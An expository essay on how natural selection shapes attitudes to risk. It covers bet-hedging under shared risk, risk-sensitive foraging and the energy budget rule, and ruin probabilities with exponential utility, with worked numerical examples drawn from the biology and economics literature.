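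Mixing works because the river has the higher average, 1.75 against 1.5, and a flood does little harm to a type that keeps most of its members elsewhere. As more members move to the river, each flood removes a larger share of the next generation. Once half the type breeds there, it no longer has an advantage over the safe type.

Biologists call this *bet-hedging*. Animals can achieve it by each choosing at random, independently of the others. If a single coin toss sent the whole type to the river or the hills, the risk would be shared again. Robson describes an example from William Cooper and Robert Kaplan, in which animals turn white or stay dark before a winter that may or may not bring snow. If the wrong colour is always fatal, a type that always turns white dies out in the first winter without snow, and a type that always stays dark dies out in the first snowy winter. A type whose members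 each turn white with probability one half loses only about half its members in any winter.

The best mixture can include a choice that looks excessively cautious. In an example from Theodore Bergstrom, which also appears in Robson's survey, a squirrel that gathers enough nuts for a long winter survives the autumn with probability ½, while one that gathers enough for a short winter survives with probability ¾ but starves if the winter is long. If the probability of a long winter is 1 per cent, the best type has 3 per cent of its members prepare for one. In a year with a long winter, 98.5 per cent of the type dies, but the survivors carry it on.

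A strict preference for mixing violates the independence axiom. Suppose an animal likes the high ground at least as much as the river. Independence then requires it to like the high ground at least as much as a lottery that sends it to the river with probability ¼ and to the high ground with probability ¾, because the two options differ only when the lottery picks the river. If it prefers the river, then by the same argument it must like the river at least as much as the lottery. The lottery's expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities of the two sites, so it can't be higher than both. Yet selection strictly favours the mixture over both pure choices. An expected-utility maximiser that is indifferent between the sites may choose at random, but its preferences give it no reason to choose the river with probability ¼ rather than any other probability.

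### A population with many utility functions

Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, propose that members of a type could differ in how much they dislike risk, so that in each generation only the bolder ones take a shared gamble. No individual then needs to randomise. The bold and the cautious belong to the same type in this model because one set of genes produces the whole range of attitudes.

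Everyone of a given type should take the safe option if it pays at least as much as the risky option does on average. Everyone should take the risky option if its *harmonic mean* (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) is at least as high as the safe payoff. Between these limits, a mixture is best. For the river, the average is 1.75 and the harmonic mean is about 0.86. The high ground pays 1.5, so a mixture is best, and it would remain best until the high ground's payoff fell to about 0.86.

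Heller and Nehama then look for a simple set of utility functions that produces roughly the right mixture for any gamble. They use *relative risk aversion*, which measures how sharply a utility function bends in proportion to the amount at stake. It is 0 for a straight line, 1 for the logarithm and 2 for −1/*x*, which values a gamble at its harmonic mean. They give the members of the population values spread evenly between 0 and 2. In the river example, the 24 per cent of animals with values below about 0.48 go to the river. This is close to the ideal quarter, and the loss in growth is negligible.

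The spread does nearly as well in general. Heller and Nehama simulated 10.7 million choices between a safe option and a randomly drawn shared gamble. Growth fell short of the highest possible rate by 2.1 per cent when everyone had logarithmic utility, 7.7 per cent when everyone was risk-neutral, and 0.14 per cent when the population was evenly spread. To close that last gap, most individuals would need preferences that no expected utility represents, and Heller and Nehama conjecture that the drawbacks of the extra brainpower would outweigh the gain. They also cite estimates from life-insurance data that put about 80 per cent of people's relative risk aversion between 0 and 2. These estimates support the predicted spread only weakly, because the range is wide and the data concern money rather than offspring.

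This repair gives each individual one utility function for shared gambles, but the type has no single function. The individual's function does not cover every gamble, because the model assumes everyone is risk-neutral about independent risk. An animal with a value of 1 would therefore use a logarithmic function for the river and a linear one for the ponds. The repair also requires that offspring not inherit their parent's position in the range. If they did, the lineages that went to the river would grow by a factor of 1.22 per generation and those on high ground by a factor of 1.5, and the mixture would disappear.

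### Births, deaths and disasters

Shared risk need not be worse than independent risk when animals breed and die continuously, as they do in Robatto and Szentes's *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*. The utility that selection favours in their model is the sum of two terms. The term for changing birth and death rates is an expected utility that treats both kinds of risk alike. The term for sudden disasters makes animals less tolerant of shared risk than of independent risk, and it is not an expected utility.

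A small calculation shows why disasters are different. Suppose one strikes every ten years on average, and each animal has an even chance of dying in it. If the deaths are independent, half the type dies each time, and the logarithm of its numbers falls by 0.69. Now suppose instead that a disaster kills either 10 per cent or 90 per cent of the type, with equal probability. Each animal's chance of dying is still one half, but the logarithm falls by 1.20 on average. Disasters then reduce the type's annual growth rate by about 0.12 instead of 0.07. This is the problem Robson identified, since the same individual odds have different consequences for the type. Robatto and Szentes therefore obtain a single utility function only for species whose shared risks are all changes in birth and death rates.

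Robson and Robalino's statement that shared risk is usually the worse kind has important exceptions when fertility and mortality depend on age. Robson and Samuelson (2019) study such populations in *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*. Independent risk still matters only through its average. For shared risk, they give conditions under which variation in the fertility of the young makes the population grow faster than it would at a constant fertility with the same mean, while variation in the fertility of the old slows growth. Shared variation in mortality speeds population growth whether it affects the young or the old.

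This result makes a single utility function harder to find. An animal whose choices fit the result would accept a shared gamble on its early births but refuse a similar one on its late births. We could write a separate function for each age, and for births and deaths, but these would not combine into one function that predicts the animal's choices throughout its life.

### Pessimistic weights

Another proposal keeps one utility function and changes the probabilities. Economists developed this theory, called *rank-dependent utility*, to accommodate people's choices between Allais's lotteries. In it, an agent ranks a gamble's outcomes from best to worst and gives each a weight that depends on both its rank and its probability. A pessimistic agent gives the best outcomes less weight than their probability and the worst outcomes more.

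Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, argue that evolution would produce such pessimism. In their model, an animal's utility function converts consumption into fertility or survival. Averaging that utility gives the correct average fertility, but it overstates the growth of the lineage, because fluctuations from year to year reduce long-run growth. In rank-dependent theory, pessimistic weights correct this error by lowering a gamble's value below its expected utility.

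They illustrate the argument with herders in northern Kenya. Goat herds grow three times as fast as camel herds, even allowing for deaths in drought, yet herders who can afford camels keep mixed herds. A household with a mixed herd of mostly camels has nearly a 70 per cent chance of surviving in the long term, compared with 0.4 per cent for a household with only goats. The figures show how misleading average growth can be, but they are not evidence that the herders weight probabilities pessimistically, because a herder who maximised the household's chance of survival would also buy camels.

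The case for using weights rather than a different utility function depends on Price and Jones's assumption that the utility function only converts consumption into fertility and survival, leaving the weights to account for fluctuations. If the function could also take the logarithm of fertility, it would make the same correction for wholly shared risk without any weights. The weights also change with the gamble. If utility is the number of offspring, a dry year at the river must have a weight of 29 per cent instead of 50 to give the correct value of 1.22. For a milder shared gamble on 2 offspring or 1, with the same odds, the weight on 2 must be 41 per cent. Price and Jones accept that the right amount of pessimism depends on the gambles an organism faces.

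Rank-dependent utility has a more serious difficulty with partly shared risk. Like expected utility, it depends only on the agent's own outcomes and their probabilities, so it gives the river and an equally productive pond the same value. It also never ranks a dominated gamble above the one that dominates it, which economists consider one of its main attractions. An animal with pessimistic weights would therefore choose the river over the slightly poorer ponds, just as an expected-utility maximiser would, and its type would lose. Pessimism is also not always the right correction. Price and Jones derive it from an approximation for small fluctuations that are unrelated from one period to the next. Under Robson and Samuelson's conditions, shared risk can increase growth, and pessimism would then make the animal avoid gambles it should take.

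### Offspring relative to the population

Okasha argues more generally that evolution is closer to the alternatives to expected utility theory than to the theory itself. He points out that a gamble over food can lower fitness in two separate ways. Each extra unit of food may add fewer young than the last, and variation in the number of young may itself be harmful. The biologist John Gillespie gave an approximate formula for the second effect, in which fitness is the average number of offspring minus half the variance when risk is shared, or minus the variance divided by the population size when risk is independent. Okasha compares the two effects to Allais's distinction between the value of money and the dislike of risk.

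Okasha's other main argument uses a result by the biologist John McNamara. The type that wins under Robson's rule also maximises a weighted average of offspring, in which the weight of each kind of year is its probability divided by the population's average number of offspring in that year. In the river population at its best mixture, those averages are 1.875 in dry years and 1.25 in floods, so the weights, rescaled to add up to one, are 0.4 for dry years and 0.6 for floods. The river is then worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5, the same as the high ground. Many alternatives to expected utility also multiply utilities by weights that differ from the probabilities and add up the results.

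The resemblance is limited, because the weights in economists' theories of human choice depend on the agent's own prospects, while McNamara's weights depend on how well the rest of the population does. Okasha leaves open whether evolution can explain the particular ways people violate expected utility.

McNamara's formula also supports the opposite conclusion. Dividing the probability of a year by the population's average offspring that year has the same effect as leaving the probability alone and dividing the animal's offspring by that average. Philip Curry, drawing on work by the biologist Alan Grafen, used this to argue that selection favours ordinary expected-utility maximisers whose utility is their number of offspring relative to the population average. In the river population, a waterside breeder leaves 3/1.875 = 1.6 times the average in a dry year and 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 times the average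 in a flood. A breeder on high ground leaves 0.8 and 1.2 times the average. Both have an expected value of 1, so neither gains by moving. If everyone were on high ground, the first animal to breed by the river would leave twice the average in a dry year and a third of it in a flood, an expected value of 1.17, so breeding by the river would spread.

The animals on high ground expect 1.5 offspring when they could expect 1.75 by the river, and Cooper and Kaplan regarded such bet-hedging as a form of altruism. Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, likewise say that selection can appear to act on the group, although each individual in their model acts independently. But measured relative to the population, the animals on high ground sacrifice nothing, because their young arrive in the years when young are scarce.

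Curry's proposal is the only one of these repairs that gives every animal the same utility function for all mixtures of risk. It is testable, because it defines utility in advance and predicts when animals will move. But its predictions require knowledge of the whole population. In the example of the river and the slightly poorer ponds, if everyone else breeds at the ponds, where the average is 1.70 every year, an animal at the river expects 1.75/1.70 = 1.03 times the average and should go there. If everyone else is at the river, an animal at the ponds expects 1.98 times the average and should choose the ponds. An observer who knew only the animal's own payoffs and odds would see it reverse its preference for no apparent reason. Growth is highest when about 5 per cent of the population breeds by the river. At that point an animal is indifferent between the two sites, so its utility function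 is consistent with the best mixture but does not produce it.

Okasha accepts Curry's mathematics but doubts that evolution could use it, because an animal would have to keep track of how many young everyone else was having. He thinks this is probably impossible for most organisms. He contrasts it with people's care for relatives, where evolution did change what individuals want so that pursuing it also serves their genes. Heller and Nehama also consider it implausible that our ancestors knew enough about the behaviour of the whole population.

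An animal can act as if it cared about relative offspring without counting anyone's young, for example by inheriting a tendency to go to the river one time in four. But this tendency would suit only that river. To choose well in an unfamiliar gamble, the animal would at least need to know how far its neighbours share the risk. According to *To maximize or randomize?*, an experimental study of financial choices, people cannot necessarily tell shared from independent risks in everyday decisions. If our ancestors could not either, selection could at best have given them a compromise that was too bold for shared risks and too cautious for independent ones.

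## How does a survival threshold change which gambles are worth taking?

In the examples so far, extra food has always had some value, but for a small animal facing a cold night, it may have none unless it brings the animal's reserves up to the amount it needs to last until morning. Bateson (2002), in *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences*, gives the example of the rufous hummingbird, which weighs 3.5 grams and feeds every 10 to 15 minutes from dawn to dusk. A few poor choices can leave it without the energy to survive the night.

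Suppose a bird has one choice left before dark. One site offers 9 units of food for certain, and another offers 6 or 12 with equal probability. If the bird needs 8 units to survive, it will survive at the certain site but only half the time if it gambles. If it needs 10, it will starve at the certain site but survive half the time if it gambles. If it needs 6 or fewer, or more than 12, the choice makes no difference.

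Biologists call this principle the *energy budget rule*. When two options have the same average, a forager that expects to end the day above its survival threshold should choose the less variable one, and a forager that expects to end below it should choose the more variable one. David Stephens derived the rule in 1981. Earlier models assumed that animals maximise their average rate of energy intake, which, as Stephens (1990) explains in *Foraging Theory*, implies that they are indifferent between options with equal averages. Experimental support for the rule is patchy, but the rule matters here because under it the same animal should avoid variance at some times and seek it at others.

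The rule assumes that selection favours the highest probability of survival. This is correct when the birds' outcomes are independent of one another, because a type's growth factor is then proportional to the share of its members that survive.

### Deriving the rule

In Stephens's model, a bird picks a site in the morning and stays there all day. He did not state this assumption, but McNamara and Houston (1992) show in *Risk-Sensitive Foraging* that his result depends on it. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) suggest in *Risky Theories* that such a model suits a choice between large feeding areas better than a choice between individual prey, since a bird that can choose again during the day faces a different problem.

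A day's food is the sum of many small finds, so it roughly follows a normal distribution. Suppose the bird starts with 12 units of energy and needs 20 at dusk. It can feed for nine hours at a steady site or a patchy one. After subtracting the energy it burns, it gains an average of 1 unit an hour at either site, so it finishes with an average of 21. The standard deviation of an hour's gain is ⅓ of a unit at the steady site and 1⅓ at the patchy one. If each hour's luck is independent, the variances add, so the standard deviation over nine hours is three times the hourly figure, or 1 unit at the steady site and 4 at the patchy one.

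The bird's *z-score* is the gap between its requirement *R* and its expected final reserves μ, divided by the standard deviation σ:

*z* = (*R* − μ)/σ

The probability of survival is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) exceeds *z*, so a lower *z* is better. The bird has an 84 per cent chance of surviving at the steady site, where *z* is −1, and a 60 per cent chance at the patchy site, where *z* is −0.25.

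If the bird starts with 10 units instead, it expects to finish with 19. Since *z* is 1 at the steady site and 0.25 at the patchy one, its chances of survival are 16 and 40 per cent, and it should choose the patchy site. In general, *z* changes with σ at the rate (μ − *R*)/σ². Extra variance therefore raises *z* and lowers the chance of survival when the bird expects to finish above its requirement, and does the opposite when it expects to finish below.

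The same formula applies to sites with different averages. A bird that expects to finish with 19 units of food at the steady site should leave for one where it expects only 18, if the standard deviation there is 4. It gets one unit less food on average, but its chance of survival rises from 16 to 31 per cent.

In this model a bird seeks variance only when it needs more food than the average yield. Half of a normal distribution lies below its mean, so such a bird will probably die whatever it chooses. Kacelnik and Bateson report that critics therefore expected variance-seeking to be very rare. But the 50 per cent limit comes from the symmetry of the normal distribution, not from the threshold. If a site gives 10 units nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, its average is 9, but a bird that needs 10 units has a 90 per cent chance of surviving there.

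### A step-shaped utility function

No utility function over gains can explain why the bird switches between the certain 9 units and the gamble on 6 or 12. Refusing the gamble implies that *u*(9) is greater than ½*u*(6) + ½*u*(12), and taking it implies the reverse.

A utility function over final reserves explains both choices. Let *u* be 1 if the bird has at least 20 units at dusk and 0 otherwise. A bird that already has 12 units will end up with 21 if it takes the certain food, and with 18 or 24 if it gambles, so the certain food has a utility of 1 and the gamble an expected utility of ½. A bird that has 10 units will end up with 19 if it takes the certain food, and with 16 or 22 if it gambles, so the certain food has a utility of 0 and the gamble an expected utility of ½. Because *u* is always 0 or 1, its average is the probability of survival, and a bird that maximises this probability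 obeys the independence axiom.

Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, use this kind of reasoning against several writers who have called animals' sensitivity to variance irrational or suboptimal. They are right that it need not be either. But it is easier to show that some utility function fits an animal's choices than to show that selection favours those choices, which requires linking the function to the animal's expected survival and reproduction.

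The step function works only while the requirement stays fixed. Suppose a colder night raises the requirement from 20 units to 22. A bird with 12 units in reserve now dies if it takes the certain food, so it should gamble. On the milder night it chose the certain food, though the possible final reserves were the same, so no function of final reserves alone fits both choices. A function of the *surplus*, meaning final reserves minus the requirement, does fit them. This function makes testable predictions only if a researcher can estimate the requirement from the temperature and the bird's size before seeing what the bird chooses.

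We could also treat survival as the outcome, with a utility of 1 for living and 0 for dying. That function stays the same in any weather. But we can't use it to predict choices about food until we specify how much food is needed to survive, which is the difficult part.

An animal may have more than one threshold. In an example from Houston and Rosenström, surviving is worth 5, and surviving with enough energy to breed is worth 7. Suppose survival takes 20 units of energy and breeding takes 28. A certain 25 units is then worth 5. An even chance of 21 or 29 is worth 6, because the animal always survives and breeds half the time. An even chance of 17 or 33 is worth only 3.5, because the animal dies half the time. All three options average 25 units, and the animal prefers the one with intermediate variance. A single utility function with two steps explains this preference, although it makes little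 sense to call the animal either risk-averse or risk-seeking.

The switch at a threshold resembles a pattern in *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of human choice, in which people often gamble to avoid losses but avoid risk when they stand to gain. Rose McDermott and colleagues have argued that the energy budget rule explains how this pattern evolved. Houston and Rosenström reject the argument because the rule is rational and prospect theory is not. Prospect theory also measures gains and losses from a reference point, often a person's current position. If a bird loses 2 units of its reserves, its current position changes but the amount it needs at dusk does not. The rule and prospect theory therefore make similar predictions only if the reference point is the amount the bird needs.

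### Far from the threshold

The energy budget rule shows whether a certain or a variable option is better, but not how much the choice affects survival. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, measure this effect by subtracting the probability of survival with a certain option from the probability with a variable option that has the same mean. Their *gradual budget rule* holds that selection for the better choice is strong when an animal expects to finish near the threshold and weakens as it expects to finish further above or below it. The table shows the chances of survival for a bird that needs 20 units.

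| Expected final reserves | Certain option | Standard deviation of 1 | Standard deviation of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| 21 | 100% | 84% | 60% |
| 20 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 19 | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Choosing the most variable option instead of the certain one lowers the bird's chance of survival by 40 percentage points at 21 units and by about 2 at 28 units. The z-scores alone would not show this difference, as Lim and colleagues point out, because *z* can change a great deal while the probability of survival barely moves.

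They conclude that a bird far above its threshold may seek variance, avoid it or ignore it, because selection against any of these is weak. Another need, such as breeding, may then determine which it does. Under their account, an animal that breaks the energy budget rule is evidence against the rule only if the mistake would have greatly reduced the animal's fitness.

This is a reasonable standard, but a small drop in survival on one night can become a large one over a winter. If a bird expected to finish with 28 units every night and always chose the most variable option, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of surviving 100 nights. A bird that always chose the certain option would be sure to survive, so selection would not be weak. The bird would have to expect about 35 units, nearly four standard deviations above its requirement, for the variable option to reduce its chance of surviving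 100 nights by less than 1 per cent.

The advice to look near the threshold also depends on one option being certain. If both options vary, as natural food sources usually do, each gives an even chance of survival at the threshold. In the table, the chances of survival for the options with standard deviations of 1 and 4 differ by 24 percentage points at 21 units but are equal at 20. A researcher comparing two variable options should therefore test animals a moderate distance from the threshold.

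McNamara and Houston describe a measure of selection pressure that multiplies the harm from a mistake by the probability of being in a position to make it. In their model of a population with enough food on average, few birds are likely to starve on a given night, so selection for seeking variance is much weaker than selection for avoiding it. Always taking the less variable option raises mortality only slightly compared with switching at the right moments, while always taking the more variable option raises it far more. We might therefore expect a general dislike of variable food to evolve more readily than switching, even in a species for which switching would be best.

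### Smoothing the step

A real bird does not know at dusk how cold the night will be. If the reserves it needs to survive are normally distributed around 20 units with a standard deviation of *s*, its utility from reserves *x* is the probability that it needs *x* or less. This utility function is S-shaped, getting steeper up to 20 units and flatter above that. As *s* shrinks towards zero, the curve approaches a step at 20 units.

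Smoothing preserves the switch but makes the right choice matter less. Suppose *s* is 2, and the bird chooses again between 9 units for certain and a gamble on 6 or 12. With 12 units in reserve, its chance of survival is 69 per cent if it takes the certain food and 57 per cent if it gambles. With 10 units in reserve, the figures are 31 and 43 per cent. In each case, the right choice adds about 12 percentage points to its chance of survival, compared with 50 when the requirement was known.

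Economists measure how sharply a utility function bends with the *Arrow–Pratt index*, −*u*″/*u*′, which is the rate at which the slope falls divided by the slope. Lim and colleagues object that a step has no such index, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Houston and Rosenström reply that the relevant utility function is the one at the time of the decision. If the bird can still feed before dusk, uncertainty about how much it will find smooths the step, just as uncertainty about the weather does. Their reply is correct for any choice made before dusk, but the objection still holds for a last choice with a known requirement.

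For the smooth curve, the index is (*x* − 20)/*s*². It is negative below 20 units, where the bird seeks variance, and positive above 20, where the bird avoids variance. Halving the uncertainty, *s*, multiplies the index by four.

The index keeps rising as the bird's reserves grow, even though the gradual budget rule implies that the preference should matter less. Suppose *s* is 4 and the bird can accept or refuse an even chance of gaining or losing 1 unit. It would give up about 0.12 units to avoid the gamble when it has 24 units, and about 0.24 when it has 28. But taking the gamble lowers its chance of survival by 0.75 percentage points at 24 units and by only 0.34 at 28. The results differ because the index measures the dislike of a gamble in food, while the gradual rule measures it in survival, which is what selection acts on. A bird with plenty of food can lose some with little effect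 on its survival.

### Two meanings of "risk-averse"

Biologists who study foraging usually call an animal risk-averse if it chooses the less variable of two options with the same average. In decision theory, a risk-averse agent prefers a certain amount to *every* gamble with that average, which requires a concave utility function. A bird with a step-shaped utility function avoids variance when it expects to finish with 21 units but seeks it when it expects to finish with 19. Its utility function is not concave, so its behaviour in the first situation is not evidence of a general aversion to risk.

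An agent with a concave utility function does not always choose the less variable option. Suppose an animal has no reserves and its utility is the square root of the food it gets. One site gives 10 units nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. Another gives 7 units four times in five and 17 otherwise. Both average 9 units, with standard deviations of 3 and 4. The expected utilities are 2.85 and 2.94, so the animal chooses the more variable site, because that site always provides some food.

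The biological labels "risk-seeking" and "risk-averse" can be misleading, because in everyday speech risk means the chance of harm. A bird choosing between a certain 9 units and a gamble on 6 or 12 counts as risk-seeking if it needs 10 units and gambles, and as risk-averse if it needs 8 and takes the certain 9. Both choices minimise its probability of death, so its attitude to danger is the same. It is also risk-neutral about survival itself, since it values each option in proportion to the probability that it will live.

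Variance is only a rough guide to that probability when food does not follow a normal distribution. McNamara and Houston describe a model by Thomas Caraco and a colleague in which two options have the same mean and variance, but one occasionally yields unusually much food and the other unusually little. Suppose site A gives 8 units four times in five and 13 otherwise, while site B gives 10 units four times in five and 5 otherwise. Both sites have a mean of 9 and a variance of 4. A bird that needs 7 units is certain to survive at A and has an 80 per cent chance at B. If it needs 9.5 units, it should choose B, where its chance is 80 per cent instead of 20. If it needs 12, it can survive only at A. The bird switches sites twice as its requirement rises, even though their variances are equal.

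## Can endless repeated gambles with a risk of ruin be summed up in one utility function?

The birds in the previous section had a deadline at dusk. Now suppose the gambles never end, the odds stay the same, and the agent wants only to avoid ever running out of reserves. An agent with 5 units of reserves faces the same prospects whether it has made ten gambles or ten thousand, so it has no reason to choose differently at different times.

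Its value function, *V*, is now its best achievable chance of lasting survival from each level of reserves. A gamble moves the agent to a new level, and its chances from there are at best the value of that level. The gamble is therefore worth the average of *V* over the levels it may lead to, and the agent should choose the gamble with the highest average. That highest average is in turn the value of the level it started from:

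*V*(*x*) = the highest average of *V*(reserves after the gamble) among the gambles available at *x*

Because the gambles have no deadline, the same function *V* appears on both sides of the equation, whereas with a deadline the *V* on the right would be the function for one fewer gamble. *V* therefore serves as a single utility function over reserves, provided that the agent has some chance of surviving forever.

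### Two gambles with a risk of ruin

Suppose an agent must repeatedly choose between two gambles, and goes broke if its reserves fall to zero or below. Gamble A adds 1 unit to its reserves with probability 0.6 and removes 1 unit with probability 0.4. Gamble B adds 2 units with probability 0.65 and removes 2 units with probability 0.35. B gains 0.6 units on average, three times A's 0.2. The table shows the agent's chance of surviving forever under three ways of choosing.

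| Reserves | Always A | Always B | B at level 1, A at all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 46.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 46.2% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| 4 | 80.2% | 71.0% | 85.4% |
| 5 | 86.8% | 84.4% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 95.5% | 98.7% |

From level 2, an agent that always chooses B goes broke as soon as its losses outnumber its wins by one. The chance that this ever happens is 0.35/0.65, or 0.538. An agent that always chooses A goes broke only when its losses outnumber its wins by two, which has a chance of (0.4/0.6)², or 0.444. B is therefore more likely to end in ruin, even though its average gain is larger. McNamara and Houston note that in models of this kind, how fast reserves grow is unimportant as long as they go up rather than down.

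At level 1, losing 1 unit ruins the agent just as losing 2 does, so B's larger loss is no disadvantage there. B also wins more often than A, and a win takes the agent to level 3 instead of level 2. Suppose the agent plays B at level 1 and A at every higher level, and let *r* be its chance of ruin from level 1. After a win with B, its chance of ever falling back to level 1 is (0.4/0.6)², or 0.444, so *r* = 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.444 × *r*, which gives *r* = 0.492. If the agent always chose A, its chance of ruin from level 1 would be 0.667.

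Ruth (1999), in *Favorable red and black on the integers with a minimum bet*, found the same effect in a casino game. The odds favour the gambler, who must stake at least 2 units each time and wants to reach a target before going broke. When the target is even, the gambler should almost always stake 2 units, but should stake all 3 when holding 3, because losing 2 would leave 1 unit, which is too little to bet.

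The survival chances in the last column of the table, about 0.508, 0.672 and 0.781 at levels 1, 2 and 3, explain all the agent's choices. At level 1, A has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.672 = 0.403 and B has 0.65 × 0.781 = 0.508. At level 2, A has 0.672 and B has 0.555, because a loss with B means ruin. At level 3, A has 0.781 and B has 0.765, and A's expected utility is also higher than B's at every level above 3.

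No plan for choosing between the gambles, such as taking B only after a run of wins, can improve on these chances. Whatever the agent's reserves, the average of *V* after either gamble is no higher than its present value, so under any plan the average after any number of gambles is at most the starting value. If the agent survives for ever, its reserves must grow without limit, because if they kept returning to some low level, a run of losses would eventually ruin it. As reserves grow, *V* approaches 1. The agent's chance of surviving for ever therefore can't exceed the starting value of *V*.

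The function also predicts choices that the agent has never made. Suppose someone offers it, just once, an even chance of gaining 3 units or losing 1. At level 2 it should accept, because accepting has an expected utility of 0.705 and refusing has 0.672. At level 1 it should refuse, because accepting has an expected utility of 0.427 and refusing has 0.508. If the offer came regularly, though, the agent's chances of survival would improve, and this would change its utility function.

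### Why the curve is exponential

From level 1 upwards, *V*(*x*) equals 1 − 0.738 × (2/3)^*x*. This ranks gambles the same way as the exponential utility function 1 − *e*^(−*ax*), where *a* is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. That function's Arrow–Pratt index of risk aversion is *a* at every level, so an agent that follows it makes the same decision about a given gamble whatever reserves it has.

The coefficient comes from gamble A. A win multiplies (2/3)^*x* by 2/3 and a loss multiplies it by 3/2. The average multiplier is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1, so A leaves expected utility unchanged. B multiplies (2/3)^*x* by 1.076 on average, which lowers expected utility, so the exponential agent always prefers A. This choice is right at every level except the first, where the agent treats a fall to −1 as worse than a fall to 0, although the chance of survival is zero at both.

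In *The Surplus Process as a Fair Game*, Gerber uses this relation to calculate an insurance company's chance of ruin. He looks for a utility function that makes the company's business a fair game, meaning that its expected utility stays constant. If the function has an upper limit and reserves cannot jump past zero, the chance of ruin is the gap between that limit and the utility of present reserves, divided by the gap between the limit and the utility of zero reserves. For an agent that always chooses A, this gives (2/3)^*x*. If the function has no upper limit, ruin is certain under mild conditions.

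*Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization* (Dutta, 1991) models an agent whose wealth changes continuously and who chooses the mean and variance of the change at each moment. An agent that wants only to survive should pick the option with the highest ratio of mean to variance, whatever its wealth. The ratio is 0.21 for gamble A and 0.16 for gamble B. The value function is again exponential, with a coefficient of twice the best ratio. That gives 0.417 for A, close to the exact 0.405. There is no exception like the one at level 1, because wealth that changes continuously can't jump past zero.

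Dutta also lets the agent discount the future, which has the same effect as a constant chance of dying from a cause other than ruin. The agent still has one exponential utility function, but discounting can change which option is best. An option with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2 gives a better chance of lasting survival than one with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.5. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the second option is better, because an agent that may not live long benefits less from a higher mean.

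### Ferguson's conjecture

In 1965 the statistician Thomas Ferguson studied gamblers who want to avoid ruin in a favourable game. As *Betting Systems in Favorable Games* (Truelove, 1970) describes it, the gambler learns the probability of winning each day and then chooses a stake, which is either doubled or lost. To prevent the gambler from avoiding ruin by never betting, the game charges a dollar after each play or requires a stake of at least a dollar. Truelove proved that the lowest possible chance of ruin in a game of *n* days approaches that of the endless game as *n* grows. Truelove also proved that one fixed rule for setting the stake from the gambler's fortune and the day's odds is optimal.

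Ferguson conjectured that minimising the chance of ruin is intrinsically related to maximising exponential utility. The link is plausible because both lead to stakes that do not grow with wealth. *Optimal Investment Policies for the Horse Race Model* (Ferguson and Gilstein, 1985) gives an example with four horses. Their chances of winning are 20, 30, 40 and 10 per cent, and they pay $7, $4, $2 and $6 per dollar staked. A gambler with logarithmic utility and a fortune of $100 bets about $8 on the first horse and $9 on the second. A gambler with exponential utility and a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar bets nearly the same amounts. If each had $1,000, the logarithmic gambler would bet $82 and $94, while the exponential gambler would still bet $8 and $9.

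Browne (1995), in *Optimal Investment Policies for a Firm With a Random Risk Process*, proved the conjecture for a firm with fluctuating income that can also buy risky shares. If idle money earns no interest, the investments that minimise the firm's chance of ruin also maximise the expected exponential utility of its wealth at any fixed date.

Suppose the firm's business earns 1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of 2 million, and that shares return 6 per cent a year with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. If the two are unrelated and the firm holds *f* million in shares, its annual gain has a mean of 1 + 0.06*f* and a variance of 4 + 0.04*f*². The ratio of mean to variance is highest when *f* is 2.77. With reserves of 10 million, holding that amount lowers the chance of ruin from 0.67 to 0.44 per cent. An investor with exponential utility and coefficient *a* holds 0.06/(0.04*a*)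 million in shares. This is also 2.77 million when *a* is 0.54, twice the firm's best ratio. Other coefficients lead to other fixed amounts, so the equivalence holds for only one exponential function.

Real insurers face sudden claims rather than smooth fluctuations. Gaier, Grandits and Schachermayer (2003), in *Asymptotic Ruin Probabilities and Optimal Investment*, show that holding a fixed amount in shares is still close to the best choice when reserves are large. In their example, an insurer collects premiums of 15 a year and pays one claim a year on average, with a mean size of 10. By holding 65 in shares, an insurer with reserves of 100 lowers the upper limit on its chance of ruin from 3.6 to 1.7 per cent. An insurer with reserves of 10,000 should hold about the same amount. Gaier and colleagues call minimising the chance of ruin an extremely conservative aim, especially for rich companies,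 and recommend capping that chance while pursuing another goal, such as dividends.

An investor with logarithmic utility would instead keep a constant fraction of wealth in shares. Gaier and colleagues report that if an insurer does this, its chance of ruin falls only as a negative power of its reserves. If the power is −2, doubling the reserves cuts a 2 per cent chance of ruin to 0.5 per cent. If the insurer keeps a fixed amount in shares, the chance falls exponentially, and doubling the reserves cuts it from 2 per cent to about 0.04 per cent. So even for the same gambles, the utility function that maximises long-run growth differs from the one that maximises the chance of survival.

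### What interest changes

Browne also proved that the conjecture is false when safe money earns interest. Fernández, Hernández-Hernández and colleagues (2008), in *An optimal investment strategy with maximal risk aversion and its ruin probability*, derive the exponential investor's policy in that case. The amount she holds in shares depends on the time left until the date at which she measures her wealth, but not on how rich she is. At 5 per cent interest, she holds 61 per cent as much ten years before that date as she does at the end, because early gains and losses have longer to grow. A firm that minimises its chance of ruin over an endless future has no such date, and its best holding depends on its reserves, so the two policies can't be the same.

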